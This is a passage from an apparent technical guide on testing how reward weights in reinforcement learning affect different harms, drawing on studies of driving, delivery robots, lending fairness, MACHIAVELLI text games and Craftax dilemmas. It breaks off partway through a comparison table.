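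Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) explain in *sensobol* that the total index T_i of a weight w_i includes its first-order effect S_i and every interaction involving that weight. T_i − S_i is therefore the share of the variance that comes from w_i interacting with other weights. If the first-order indices sum to 1, there are no interactions. A weight whose total index is 0 has no influence anywhere in the range, so the analyst can leave it out of later sweeps.

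The delivery table can serve as an example if its nine cells are equally likely and y is the number of cyclist injuries. The variance of y across the cells is 1.88. Averaged over the cyclist weight, y is 4, 4 and 4.33 for pedestrian weights of 1, 2 and 4. These averages hardly differ, so the pedestrian weight's first-order index is tiny.

| Weight | First-order index | Total index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
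| Pedestrian weight w_p | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Cyclist weight w_c | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Raising the pedestrian weight to 4 increases cyclist injuries from 4 to 6 when the cyclist weight is low and reduces them from 4 to 1 when the cyclist weight is high. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so the pedestrian weight's first-order index for cyclist injuries is near zero, but its total index is larger because it includes the interaction between the two weights. The total indices of the two weights add up to more than 1 because both include this interaction.

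These numbers depend on the range of weights tested. If the company had tested only weights of 1 and 2, Fast would have been best everywhere and there would have been no variance to divide. The indices also do not show whether a weight raises or lowers harm, or where a switching point lies.

Estimating the indices by random sampling takes many training runs. The usual method draws two separate sets of N settings. For each weight, it also makes a copy of the first set with that weight's values replaced by those from the second. With k weights, this makes N·(k + 2) settings. Puy and colleagues use N = 1,024 in their illustrations. At that size, three weights would need 5,120 runs with only one seed per setting, or 15,360 hours at three hours a run. An analyst who has already trained a full grid can instead compute the indices for the grid's levels from its 125 averages. Differences between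 seeds will inflate the gap a little, because most of the leftover noise looks like interaction.

Puy and colleagues also caution that variance may be a poor summary when results are highly skewed or fall into separate clusters. Harm data often do both, because rare severe episodes skew them and a switch between policies produces clusters, like the 1, 4 and 6 injuries in the table. The indices can show which weights to investigate further, but the analyst still has to examine the harm at individual settings.

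### Reading a sensitivity curve

A sensitivity curve, which plots a measured result against the weight, is the natural way to display the effect of a single weight. Patterson and colleagues explain how to read such curves for hyperparameters. A smooth bowl suggests that the range and spacing were suitable. A sharp V may come from testing too few values, so more should be tested near the bend. If the best result is at the end of the range, the best value may lie beyond it. A curve that is nearly flat over a wide range suggests that the setting has little effect on the result.

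Two of these readings need care when the curve shows harm instead of performance. A flat curve may mean that behaviour is robust or that the penalty never had any effect, and only a comparison with the zero-penalty baseline can distinguish the two. A best value at the end of the range is not in itself a reason to extend the range, because harm is often lowest at the highest weight, where the agent may have stopped doing its task. Plotting the task score alongside harm shows whether it has.

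Averages can also mislead near a switching point, where some seeds may produce one policy and the rest another, so the average matches neither. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting individual runs as well as the average.

An early sweep of a safety penalty found an abrupt change. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, which dates from about 2020, used SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of living cells grow, oscillate and die out. Agents earn reward for creating patterns, removing them or reaching an exit, and lose it for side effects on other patterns. The company, which makes software for tracking experiments, scored agents with one formula regardless of the penalty they had trained with:

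score = 75·(reward) + 25·(1 − length/1000) − 200·(side effects)

In the creation task, every trained agent scored below zero, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. In the removal task, small penalty weights made little difference. Above a weight of about 0.35, task performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero. Performance fell before safety improved, so both were poor for part of the range and no weight in between gave a good compromise.

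The dip at the middle weights suggests that training failed to find the best policy there. Agents with lower penalty weights did the task better and were no less safe, so their policies would have earned more reward at the middle weights too, unless the training penalty measured side effects differently from the final score.

In the navigation task, Weights & Biases varied the penalty weight together with the discount factor. The discount factor had only a weak effect on the score. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but substantial damage remained. No setting reliably taught the agent to act safely, which required walking through robust yellow patterns and avoiding fragile green ones. If no setting in a sweep produces the desired behaviour, testing more values between them is unlikely to help.

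### Short training runs

Stopping training early can reduce the compute a sweep needs. Li's satellite study does this with a method that would suit an ethical sweep, though the study itself has no ethical content. Its reward has five weights, for data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness. For each of three unfamiliar patterns of demand, Li changed one weight at a time by 20%, trained for 50,000 steps instead of the usual 500,000, and measured the data rate. Raising the switching penalty by 20% increased the data rate by 157 megabits per second under one pattern and by 130 under another.

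These gains are probably overestimates, because Li reports only the largest one for each pattern across three rounds of tests. If every round covered all five weights, each reported gain is the best of 15 noisy results.

Longer training did not confirm them either. Li adopted weights that the short runs favoured, including a switching weight of 0.96 for one pattern, and let the weights change with demand during training. The data rate averaged 103 megabits per second, with a standard deviation of 97. A system with almost constant weights, whose switching weight never exceeded 0.042, reached 342 megabits per second. Li blames the weight changes, which occurred roughly every 198 steps and left the agent without a stable reward to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the two systems' weights differed in both size and stability, so the comparison does not show whether the short runs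 had identified good weights.

A short run mainly measures how an agent behaves early in learning, which could bias estimates of harm. Under a heavy penalty, an agent may at first do very little and hurt nobody, then cause harm later as it learns to do the task. Before relying on short runs, an analyst should train a few widely separated settings to the end and check that they rank in the same order as in the short runs.

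### One policy for many weights

A reward-conditioned policy takes the reward weights as an input, so an analyst can change them without retraining. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one for simulated driving. At the start of each episode, every car received ten randomly drawn reward settings, such as a collision penalty between 0 and 3. The network took these settings as input along with the car's view of the road, and learned to drive according to them. Training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

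Distelzweig and colleagues tested the settings in 1,000 difficult scenarios with rule-based traffic, starting from a "normal" driving style and changing one setting at a time. The table shows four of the six changes.

| Change | Intended effect | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.9% | Little change |
| Comfort penalty from 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode | Mean speed rose by 0.84 m/s |
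| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | Mean speed fell from 8.95 to 6.72 m/s | Comfort violations rose to 4.83 per episode |
| Lane-alignment weight from 0.013 to 0.00025 | No clear change | Little change |

Cutting the adjustable part of the collision penalty tenfold had a surprisingly small effect, partly because the full penalty also includes a tenth of the car's speed. At the average speed of about 9 metres per second, the full penalty fell from 3.9 to 1.2, roughly a threefold cut. A collision also ends the episode, so the car still loses the reward for reaching its goal. An analyst who varies one number in a formula should work out how much the total penalty changes.

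The rise from 37 to 49 collisions in 1,000 scenarios is uncertain. If the two sets of trips were independent, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Comparing the same scenarios under both settings could give a more precise answer. But the results come from a single conditioned network, and any quirk of its training affects every setting, so training runs with separate seeds are still necessary.

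A reward-conditioned policy may also behave differently from one retrained at each weight, partly because training covers some settings less often than others. Distelzweig and colleagues drew collision penalties evenly between 0 and 3, so only a tenth of the cars had a penalty below 0.3, and the network was trained less on those low values. Sisask and colleagues, who also trained reward-conditioned driving policies, reduced this problem for two of their weights by drawing half of the values from a low range and half from a high one.

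A single network must also cover every combination of settings. It may blend the behaviours for neighbouring settings, which would make an abrupt switch in behaviour gradual or move it to a different weight.

Conditioned and retrained policies also learn in different traffic. Both driving studies used self-play, in which the policy being trained controls all the cars. A conditioned policy therefore learns among cars with many different weights, while a policy retrained at one setting would learn among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the surrounding traffic matters. A policy trained by self-play with one fixed, simple reward almost never collided with copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher in rule-based traffic.

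If a company plans to sell a car with adjustable settings, testing the conditioned policy directly is the right approach. If it plans to choose one set of weights and train a policy for them, it needs to retrain at a few settings and compare the resulting policies. Retraining can take a long time. Each of Sisask and colleagues' models took 8 to 10 days to train on one graphics processor, so even the 65-run design would take at least 520 days on the same hardware.

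### Mixing two trained models

Another shortcut is to train a model at each end of a range and average their network parameters to get something in between. Ji's *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) tests this on small classifiers with 322 network parameters each. They face choices such as whether to keep a promise to run a workshop for two people or run a different one for five. Ji trained a shared starting model, copied it, and taught one copy to keep the promise and the other to help the larger group. The mixed model is

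θ_mix = θ_promise + α·(θ_group − θ_promise)

where each θ is a full list of network parameters and α runs from 0 to 1.

At the halfway point, the mixed model chose the larger group in 60% of the conflicts. Ji also changed the promise-keeping model's parameters by the same amount in random directions, and none of its choices switched. At α = 0.75, the mixed model chose the larger group in 97.5% of the conflicts, while random changes of the same size switched 2% of the promise-keeping model's choices. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

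A switched answer could still come from damage, such as a lost ability to compare numbers. As a control, Ji asked which option keeps the promise, which helps more people, and which to choose when the same option does both, and then swapped the order of the options. The halfway model got all of these checks right. Its choices also varied with the size of the benefit. It broke the promise in the three test cases where doing so helped three more people, and kept it in the two where breaking it would have helped only one more.

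In a second experiment, Ji compared mixing with a single training step towards favouring the larger group, scaled so that both changed the parameters by the same amount. The training step switched 98% of the conflicts and mixing only 25%, so without the control questions the training step would have looked better. Those questions showed that it also reduced accuracy at identifying the larger group from 100% to 85%, while mixing left accuracy unchanged.

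Mixing remains unproven as a substitute for a weight sweep. Ji's classifiers learned from labelled answers instead of rewards, and Ji cautions against drawing conclusions about general language models. The experiments also included no models trained to intermediate priorities, so they do not show whether a halfway mix behaves like a model trained with halfway weights. Mixing works best for models with a common starting point, because two networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places, and averaging the networks may destroy that skill.

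### Confirming the results with full runs

Methods that need little compute are most useful for choosing which weights to test with full training runs. An analyst can use them to look for apparent switching points, then fully train agents on both sides of each one and at a few extreme settings where several weights are high or low together.

These confirmation runs need new seeds. Patterson and colleagues warn of maximisation bias, which means that the best of many noisy estimates is usually better than the true value. Suppose 25 weight settings all cause four injuries per 1,000 trips, and the estimate for each has a standard error of one injury. The lowest of the 25 estimates would average about two. A company that chose that setting would expect to halve its injuries, but the rate would still be four per 1,000 trips.

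## Does reducing one harm increase another?

Penalising one harm more heavily can increase another harm, reduce it too, or leave it unchanged. To find out which, an analyst has to record each category of harm separately every time a weight changes.

### A table of weights and harms

The results fit in a table with one row for each reward weight and one column for each harm category. Each cell gives the change in one harm when the analyst raises one weight and keeps the others fixed:

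change = (average harm with the weight raised) − (average harm at the starting weights)

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines along busy corridors, and its reward has separate penalties for hitting patients, hitting staff and delivering late. Engineers double each penalty's weight in turn, retrain the robot with several seeds, and count incidents per 10,000 trips. The figures below are invented, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

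| Weight doubled | Patients hit | Staff hit | Late deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | −6 (−9 to −3) | +4 (+1 to +7) | +1 (−4 to +6) | −1 |
| Staff | +1 (−2 to +4) | −5 (−8 to −2) | 0 (−5 to +5) | −4 |
| Lateness | +3 (+1 to +5) | +2 (−1 to +5) | −12 (−17 to −7) | −7 |

The diagonal cells, from the top left to the cell containing −12, show whether each penalty reduces the harm it targets. A value near zero suggests that the penalty does not work at this setting. The off-diagonal cells show side effects. A positive number there is a harm transfer if the penalty also reduced the harm it targets. For example, doubling the patient weight makes the robot safer for patients but more dangerous for staff.

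The total falls in every row, so a hospital that looked only at totals would approve all three changes. As in the delivery example, one group's gain hides another's loss. The total also counts unlike harms equally, so in the last row twelve fewer late deliveries outweigh five more collisions with people.

Each category of harm needs its own confidence interval because some harms are much rarer than others. Suppose the robot causes 400 light bumps and 4 serious injuries. If incidents are independent, the total typically varies by about 20 by chance, so it would not reveal a doubling of serious injuries from 4 to 8. A separate count would show the doubling, but the engineers would need many more trips to be confident that it wasn't due to chance.

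A side effect may exist even if its interval includes zero. If the interval for doubling the patient weight runs from four fewer late deliveries to six more, the hospital needs more data to know whether doubling it makes late deliveries more common. The intervals should also account for differences between training runs. With five agents at each of two weights, a 95% interval extends about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds on either side of the estimated change.

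Large tables are likely to contain false positives. Ten weights and ten harm categories give 90 off-diagonal cells, so even if no weight had any side effects, about four or five of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. The cells that stand out need confirmation runs with new seeds, as do the best settings in a sweep.

The table also needs a column for the task score, since every harm may fall because the robot hardly leaves its charging station. The changes are measured from one starting point with one step size, so an analyst should repeat the table at several settings.

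### Risk to other road users and risk to the car

Driving is a good test case for harm transfer because a car may be able to protect its passengers at other people's expense. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, a retitled version of *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained EthicAR and several simpler agents in simulation. They used 1,300 scenarios for training and 75 other scenarios for testing, all drawn from real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo.

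The ethical cost, which most of the agents had to keep below a limit, has three parts:

cost = ω_B·(average risk) + ω_E·(inequality of risk) + ω_M·(worst harm)

The first term is the average risk across everyone on the road, where risk is collision probability times severity. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The third depends on the most severe harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. All three terms have a weight of 3.33.

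Severity depends on how much a crash would change each party's speed, and the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the total change. This gives pedestrians some extra protection even without a separate reward weight for them.

For comparison, Li and Okhrin trained agents with a "selfish" cost that counts only the risk to the agent's own vehicle. An agent trained with neither cost posed an average risk of 0.398 to others and 0.082 to itself. The table gives the results for the other agents at a cost limit of 0.6, the strictest of the three. The last agent in the table has no limit because its cost is a fixed penalty in the reward.

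| Agent | Risk to others, selfish cost | Risk to others, ethical cost | Own risk, selfish cost | Own risk, ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EthicAR | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Without extra practice on risky moments | 0.154 ± 0.128 | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Without memory of earlier moments | 0.158 ± 0.131 | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

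For the full agent, the ethical cost produced lower risk than the selfish cost, both for others and for the car itself. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the driver, which is plausible because avoiding a collision spares both parties. But the selfish cost alone reduced the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099, about nine-tenths of the reduction achieved with the ethical cost.

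The simpler agents did not show the same benefit. The agent without memory posed more risk to others under the ethical cost (0.213) than under the selfish cost (0.158). Across all three limits, the ethical cost did worse in five of the seven comparisons available for the simpler agents. Adding an ethical term to the objective therefore did not reliably produce more ethical driving, and whether it helped seems to have depended on the training method.

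The spreads are about as large as the averages, so these differences are uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 75 scenarios, the 95% interval is about 0.005 to 0.051 for the full agent's advantage of 0.028, and about 0.002 to 0.108 for the 0.055 disadvantage of the agent without memory. Both intervals barely exclude zero and don't account for differences between training runs. The evidence for the full agent is stronger at the middle limit of 0.75, where its risk to others was 0.088 with the ethical cost and 0.157 with the selfish cost.

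At the loosest limit, 1.0, the ethical cost reduced the full agent's risk to others from 0.119 to 0.099 but raised its own risk from 0.025 to 0.031. This may be harm transfer, but the increase is small and could be noise. Tightening the limit did not always reduce risk. When trained with the ethical cost, the agent without memory posed more risk to others at a limit of 0.6 (0.213) than at 1.0 (0.166).

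A larger gap in the evidence is that the "others" column combines pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. A policy could therefore move risk from people in other cars to cyclists without changing that column.

### Would more weight on pedestrians protect them?

Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in the ethical cost, but write that simple weight adjustments can give pedestrians and cyclists stronger protection. Their experiments do not test this claim. They vary the cost limit, the type of cost and the training method, and the appendix gives only one value for each ethical weight. The abstract of the November 2025 revision reports 25–45% fewer conflicts across five seeds and two benchmarks, at matched task success, but does not mention a weight sweep.

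The cost formula can reward an increase in danger that benefits no one. Suppose a car's own risk is 0.02 and a pedestrian's is 0.10. The average risk is 0.06 and the difference is 0.08, which add up to 0.14. If the car's risk rises to 0.10 and the pedestrian's stays at 0.10, the average rises to 0.10 but the difference falls to zero, so the sum falls to 0.10. With equal weights on the two terms, the total cost also falls, as long as the worst possible harm stays the same.

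Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that equality improves because someone becomes worse off and nobody becomes better off. In EthicAR's cost function, the same arithmetic applies to whichever road user has the lowest risk, however many others are on the road. Levelling down stops reducing the total cost when ω_E is less than half of ω_B. The trained agents show no clear sign of levelling down, perhaps because a car can rarely endanger itself without endangering someone else. A sweep of the weights should still include ω_E/ω_B ratios above and below one half.

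Extra weight on pedestrians would also change which risks count as equal in the cost. If the designer multiplies pedestrians' risk by three, the inequality term is zero when their actual risk is one-third of everyone else's. The agent can approach that point by making pedestrians safer or by making drivers less safe. The multiplication also raises the total cost, so an unchanged limit becomes stricter. Any improvement for pedestrians might then come from more cautious driving in general rather than from their higher priority.

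A proper test would retrain the agents with several pedestrian and cyclist weights, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, using several seeds at each. It would report risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and the agent's own passengers. To separate the effect of prioritising pedestrians and cyclists from the effect of a stricter constraint, the researchers could repeat the runs with the limit on average cost adjusted to be equally hard to meet at each weight. They should include the agent without memory, because the ethical cost appeared to backfire for that agent. They would also need enough test scenarios in which pedestrians and cyclists are at risk.

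Levelling down is a known problem in lending. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) studies a lender whose decisions affect applicants' future credit scores. A rejected applicant cannot build a record of repayment, and one who defaults ends up with a lower score. Some earlier methods maximise the lender's profit while requiring two groups to end up with equal scores. Blandin and Kash point out that such a method can meet this requirement by lowering the better-off group's scores without helping the other group.

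Their alternative is a weighted sum with a separate term for the groups' scores:

R = λ_D·(lender's utility) + λ_Q·(sum of the groups' scores) + λ_F·(equality)

The score term, the middle term in Blandin and Kash's formula, penalises levelling down, which means lowering the better-off group's score to make the groups more equal. As long as the same group stays ahead, lowering its score by one unit reduces the score term by one unit and raises the equality term by one unit. The score term is weighted by λ_Q and the equality term by λ_F, so if the lender's utility and later effects are left aside, levelling down raises the total only when λ_F is larger than λ_Q. Blandin and Kash also derive weight settings that guarantee no harm to the disadvantaged group, the advantaged group or both, compared with a policy that considers only the lender.

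A loss to the better-off group can be acceptable, since helping a disadvantaged group often makes the other group worse off. Designers can use a table of weights and harms to check whether the disadvantaged group gained when the better-off group lost. If the equality weight lowers the better-off group's score and raises the disadvantaged group's, the designer has a trade-off to judge, but if the disadvantaged group's score stays the same, the weight has only done harm.

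### Steering one kind of wrongdoing at a time

The driving study has two measures of harm, while MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games, has many more. Pan and colleagues published the games in 2023 to measure how agents trade ethical behaviour for points. The 134 games contain more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player picks an action, and labels record whether the action involves deception, killing, stealing or other wrongdoing.

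Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games and ten kinds of violation. They first trained an agent to earn points in each game. Then they steered it away from one violation at a time without retraining it, using a classifier that estimates whether an action involves that violation. The steered policy mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α)·P_game(a) + α·P_ethics(a)

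P_game favours actions that the agent predicts will earn points, and P_ethics favours actions that the classifier classifies as free of the chosen violation. The steering strength α ranges from 0, where the trained agent alone determines the action, to 1, where the classifier alone does. Unlike a reward weight, α changes behaviour without further training, but adjusting it raises the same question about side effects.

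Mujtaba and colleagues scale violation counts so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The unsteered agent scored 162 for total violations. At full strength, steering against killing reduced the killing score from 162 to 50, and steering against deception reduced the deception score from 142 to 65. The steered agents averaged 95 for total violations, a much smaller drop than for most of the violations they were steered against.

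The score for each violation comes from a different agent, steered against that violation. These scores form the diagonal of a table of weights and harms, so they do not show that any single agent avoids all the violations at once.

Most of the drop in the total probably has little to do with ethics. The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) shows this with a control that also steers agents *towards* each violation. The table below gives each violation's score for agents steered against or towards that violation, and the total averaged over all such agents.

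| | Unsteered | Against, α = 0.2 | Towards, α = 0.2 | Against, α = 0.8 | Towards, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 92 | 111 | 71 | 159 |
| Killing | 162 | 104 | 117 | 74 | 144 |
| Physical harm | 180 | 104 | 120 | 75 | 146 |
| All violations | 162 | 106 | 108 | 96 | 110 |
| Game points | 29.7 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

Light steering towards killing reduced killing from 162 to 117. Light steering either towards or away from killing also cut the agent's points by about a third and reduced its total violations to almost the same level in both cases. This is probably because any steering disrupts the behaviour the agent learned, and getting a high score in these games involves a lot of wrongdoing. Comparing a steered agent with the unsteered one therefore mixes the effect of the ethical target with the effect of playing worse.

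Comparing the two directions at the same strength removes most of this problem. At α = 0.8, the targeted violation averaged 79 with steering against it and 139 with steering towards it, a difference of 60, while the totals differed by 13. If the total is roughly an average of the ten violations, the target accounts for 6 of those 13 points, and the other nine violations moved in the same direction by an average of about 8 points each. Reducing one kind of wrongdoing therefore slightly reduced the others on average.

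That average can hide an increase in one violation as another decreases. Mujtaba and colleagues found that, across steered agents, killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and power-seeking were negatively correlated with deception and spying. They suggest that the alternative to a serious wrong in these games is often a milder one, so an agent that avoids killing a guard may lie to him instead. Many people would accept that exchange, but an auditor should know how many lies replace each killing.

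A correlation between two harms does not measure how much one rises when the other is reduced, and it can be weakly negative even when reducing one has no effect on the other. Suppose each of ten agents reduces a different violation and leaves the other nine at the ordinary level. One agent kills less, another deceives less, and the other eight do both at the ordinary level. The correlation between killing and deception is then about −0.11, although no agent exchanged one for the other. Stronger evidence would be a full table of how each violation changes as steering against another gets stronger, such as how much deception rises with steering against killing, with steering towards killing as a control.

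Some links between the columns come from how the harms are defined. Every killing also counts as physical harm, so reducing one tends to reduce the other. The label for intending harm applies only if the harm has not occurred. If an agent plans an attack but gives up, the violation may therefore move from the physical-harm column to the intending-harm column, which looks like one harm replacing another even though nobody got hurt.

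The extended version also tests pairs of targets. Its formula averages the classifiers, so each target gets half of the steering strength. At α = 0.5, steering against physical harm alone reduced it to 85, compared with 100 for random play. Physical harm was 93 when non-physical harm was the second target and 100 when deception was. Non-physical harm followed a similar pattern, at 89 alone, 89 with physical harm as the second target and 98 with deception. This fits the correlations, since adding a second target weakened the reduction less when the two harms tend to fall together than when one tends to replace the other.

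Broad penalties can reduce some harms without increasing others. Mujtaba and colleagues also trained agents with an earlier method, the "artificial conscience" designed by Pan and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty during training when a classifier predicts immorality, loss of well-being or power-seeking. All ten violations fell compared with the ordinary agent, but unevenly, with spying falling from 130 to 111 and physical harm from 180 to 113. Total violations fell to 106, and the agent still earned 27.7 points. Steering at α = 0.5 reduced the total to 100 but earned only 15.6 points, so the artificial conscience did better if both points and ethics matter.

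Scores varied so much between games that small side effects would be hard to detect. Across the ten games, the ordinary agent's deception score averaged 142 with a standard deviation of 139, and its trespassing score averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325. The reductions in trespassing, stealing and spying were not statistically significant. The physical harm score at α = 0.5 is also inconsistent between sources, at 85 in the main results and 104 in the significance table. The 104 is probably an error, because 85 falls between the scores at α = 0.4 (90) and α = 0.6 (82).

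The quality of the classifiers also matters. The fairness classifier was 67% accurate, but unfair actions are so rare that only about one in 75 of the actions it flagged was unfair. Steering against unfairness at α = 0.8 left the score at 103, and steering towards it gave 102. Such similar scores show that the penalty is based on a bad measurement, so the analyst should check the classifier before concluding that the agent cannot be made fairer.

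These results may also understate the side effects of changing reward weights. Steering adjusts the agent's choices one at a time, whereas an agent trained with a heavy penalty on killing can learn a whole strategy built on deception. Measuring these side effects would require retraining the agents with a separate weight for each type of violation.

### When there is not enough to go round

Reducing one harm can also increase another when preventing both requires the same limited resource. A hospital with a fixed number of follow-up appointments cannot give one patient an appointment without withholding it from another. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) examines this kind of limit in systems that score people's risk and offer help or another intervention to everyone above a threshold. The study does not use reinforcement learning; the scores stay fixed and only the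 threshold changes.

The preferred threshold minimises a weighted sum:

loss = w_s·(high-risk people missed) + w_f·(low-risk people selected) + w_e·(gap between groups)

The three weights stand for safety, efficiency and equity. The first two harms are rates, and the gap is the difference between groups in the share of high-risk people the system finds. A cap limits the share of people selected, to 25% in the main experiments. If the preferred threshold would select too many people, the system raises it until the selection is within the cap.

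A heavier safety weight lowers the preferred threshold, because selecting more people means missing fewer who need help. Once the preferred number of people exceeds the cap, raising the weight further changes nothing. The cap set the threshold in 32% of cases at a safety weight of 0.5, 72% at 1, 98% at 2 and 100% from 3 upwards. Where the cap always sets the threshold, every cell in the safety row of a table of weights and harms would be zero. An analyst might conclude that the system is robust to the safety weight, when the cap is preventing it from selecting more people.

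The equity weight loses its effect in the same way when the cap sets the threshold. It can change the results only by making the threshold stricter than the cap requires, which leaves some places unused. With COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, raising the equity weight from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the average gap between groups from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of high-risk people found from 32.5% to 26.2%.

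This is another case of levelling down. Everyone faces the same threshold, so a stricter one cannot increase the share of high-risk people found in either group. The overall share fell by 6.3 percentage points, while the gap narrowed by only 3.1. If the same group was behind throughout, the share found in that group must also have fallen, by at least 3.2 points. Reporting only the gap would show an improvement in fairness and hide the losses in both groups, which separate figures for each group would reveal.

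Setting a different threshold for each group could move places from one group to the other instead of leaving them empty. Singh, Kalita and Singh rule this out because US law often forbids it, for instance in hiring and lending. The harm that a weight can transfer therefore depends on both the weight and the actions the system is allowed to take.

A table of this kind requires separate 95% intervals for the share found and for the gap. For one model predicting income, the share found was 55.6% (95% interval 54.6% to 56.6%) and the gap was 9.4 points (9.2 to 9.7). These intervals come from resampling the test data 1,000 times without retraining the model, so they leave out differences between training runs.

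The cap set the threshold in 80.8% of the study's 9,000 configurations. This figure depends on the range of weights, which is reported inconsistently. The methods section lists safety weights from 1 to 3 and equity weights from 0.5 to 2, but the results include a safety weight of 0.5 and an equity weight of 3. The configurations also may not all be different settings, because nine combinations of dataset and model times 1,000 resamples equals 9,000.

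The cap had a larger effect than the weights. Raising it from 10% to 30% of people increased the average share of high-risk people found from 25.5% to 52.5% and narrowed the average gap between groups from 14.2 to 11.9 points. No change in the equity weight reduced both harms together. An analyst who finds a harm transfer under a fixed budget should therefore vary the budget too, because the transfer may come from the shortage rather than the weights.

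## Can an agent be ethical on average and still do serious harm?

An agent can stay within a limit on average harm and still do serious harm in some episodes, because harmless episodes offset very harmful ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained simulated robots to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One method's agents had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but averaged 139 in the worst tenth of their episodes. Whether training discourages this pattern depends partly on whether it applies the utility function to the average outcome of many episodes or to each episode separately.

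### Two orders of calculation

Let G be the vector return of one episode, such as its points and its violations, and let u be the utility function. A designer can maximise either of two quantities:

utility of the average = u(E[G])

average utility = E[u(G)]

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses a commuter to illustrate the difference between scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones and only the average journey time matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to plan for each day separately.

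Suppose two agents each play ten episodes and earn 30 points in every one. Steady commits one violation per episode. Erratic commits none in nine episodes and ten in the last. If the designer subtracts two points per violation, Steady scores 28 every time. Erratic scores 30 nine times and 10 once, which also averages 28. The average outcome is the same for both agents, 30 points and one violation, and its score is 28 as well. With a weighted sum the two orders always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

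E[w₀·R − w₁·V] = w₀·E[R] − w₁·E[V]

R is the number of points in an episode, and V is the number of violations. Steady and Erratic tie at every pair of weights, so no weight sweep can distinguish them.

A threshold in the reward can lead an agent to behave ethically on average and still do serious harm. For example, an episode's points might count only if the agent stays within a limit on violations, with each violation also subtracting one point.

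| Rule | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, in either order | 28 | 28 |
| Limit of one violation, applied to the average outcome | 29 | 29 |
| Limit of one violation, applied to each episode | 29 | 26 |
| Limit of zero violations, applied to each episode | −1 | 26 |

The threshold exposes Erratic's bad episode only when the designer applies it to each episode separately. But the ranking reverses in the last row, where the limit is zero. Steady breaks that rule in every episode and Erratic in only one, so the agent that concentrates its harm scores better on the per-episode calculation.

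### Four ways to train an agent in Craftax

Singh and colleagues tested whether the order of calculation matters in practice. They set up three dilemmas in Craftax, each meant to reward bad behaviour:

- **No Killing:** cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability:** wood is valuable, but every unit beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
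- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation. Closer kills count as self-defence.

They trained agents in four ways. The simplest was a fixed penalty of ten points per violation, in versions that ended the episode at the first violation, at the fourth or not at all. The others were a weighted sum with five different ethical weights, a Lagrangian multiplier with average limits from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode, and a utility function applied to each episode:

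u = σ(12·(k + 0.5 − v))·R − c·v

Here v is the number of violations in the episode, k is the number tolerated and c is the penalty for each violation. The function σ changes smoothly from close to 1 when v is at most k to close to 0 when v is larger. With k and c both set to 1, an episode worth 34 points scores about 33 with one kill and about −2 with two. The penalty is deliberately smaller than the roughly 2.5 points a kill earns, so the agent has a reason to commit the violations it is allowed.

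A second kill therefore loses the agent about 35 points but, as with any large penalty, the agent can still accept a small risk of a second kill when the gain is big enough.

Standard algorithms need a reward at every step, so the researchers set each reward to the change in u since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. The agent also needs information about whether it has already used its allowance, so its observations included running totals of points and penalties.

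The study used 183 training runs, with three seeds at every setting. Each run lasted a billion game steps, or about three hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then scored every agent in the same environment, where a detector counted violations without punishing them or ending the episode. Craftax's own achievement record registers each type of creature only once per episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed one.

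### Similar averages, different worst episodes

On No Killing, an agent with no ethical training averaged 37.1 points and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of its episodes. Cutting the kills almost to zero lowered every method's score by five or six points. Between these extremes, the methods fell on roughly the same curve of mean return against mean violations. A weight sweep can already reach the convex hull of these averages, so a per-episode method has little room to improve on them.

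The worst episodes did differ. The table compares three agents with similar returns.

| | Per-episode utility, limit of 1 | Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | Weighted sum, ethical weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
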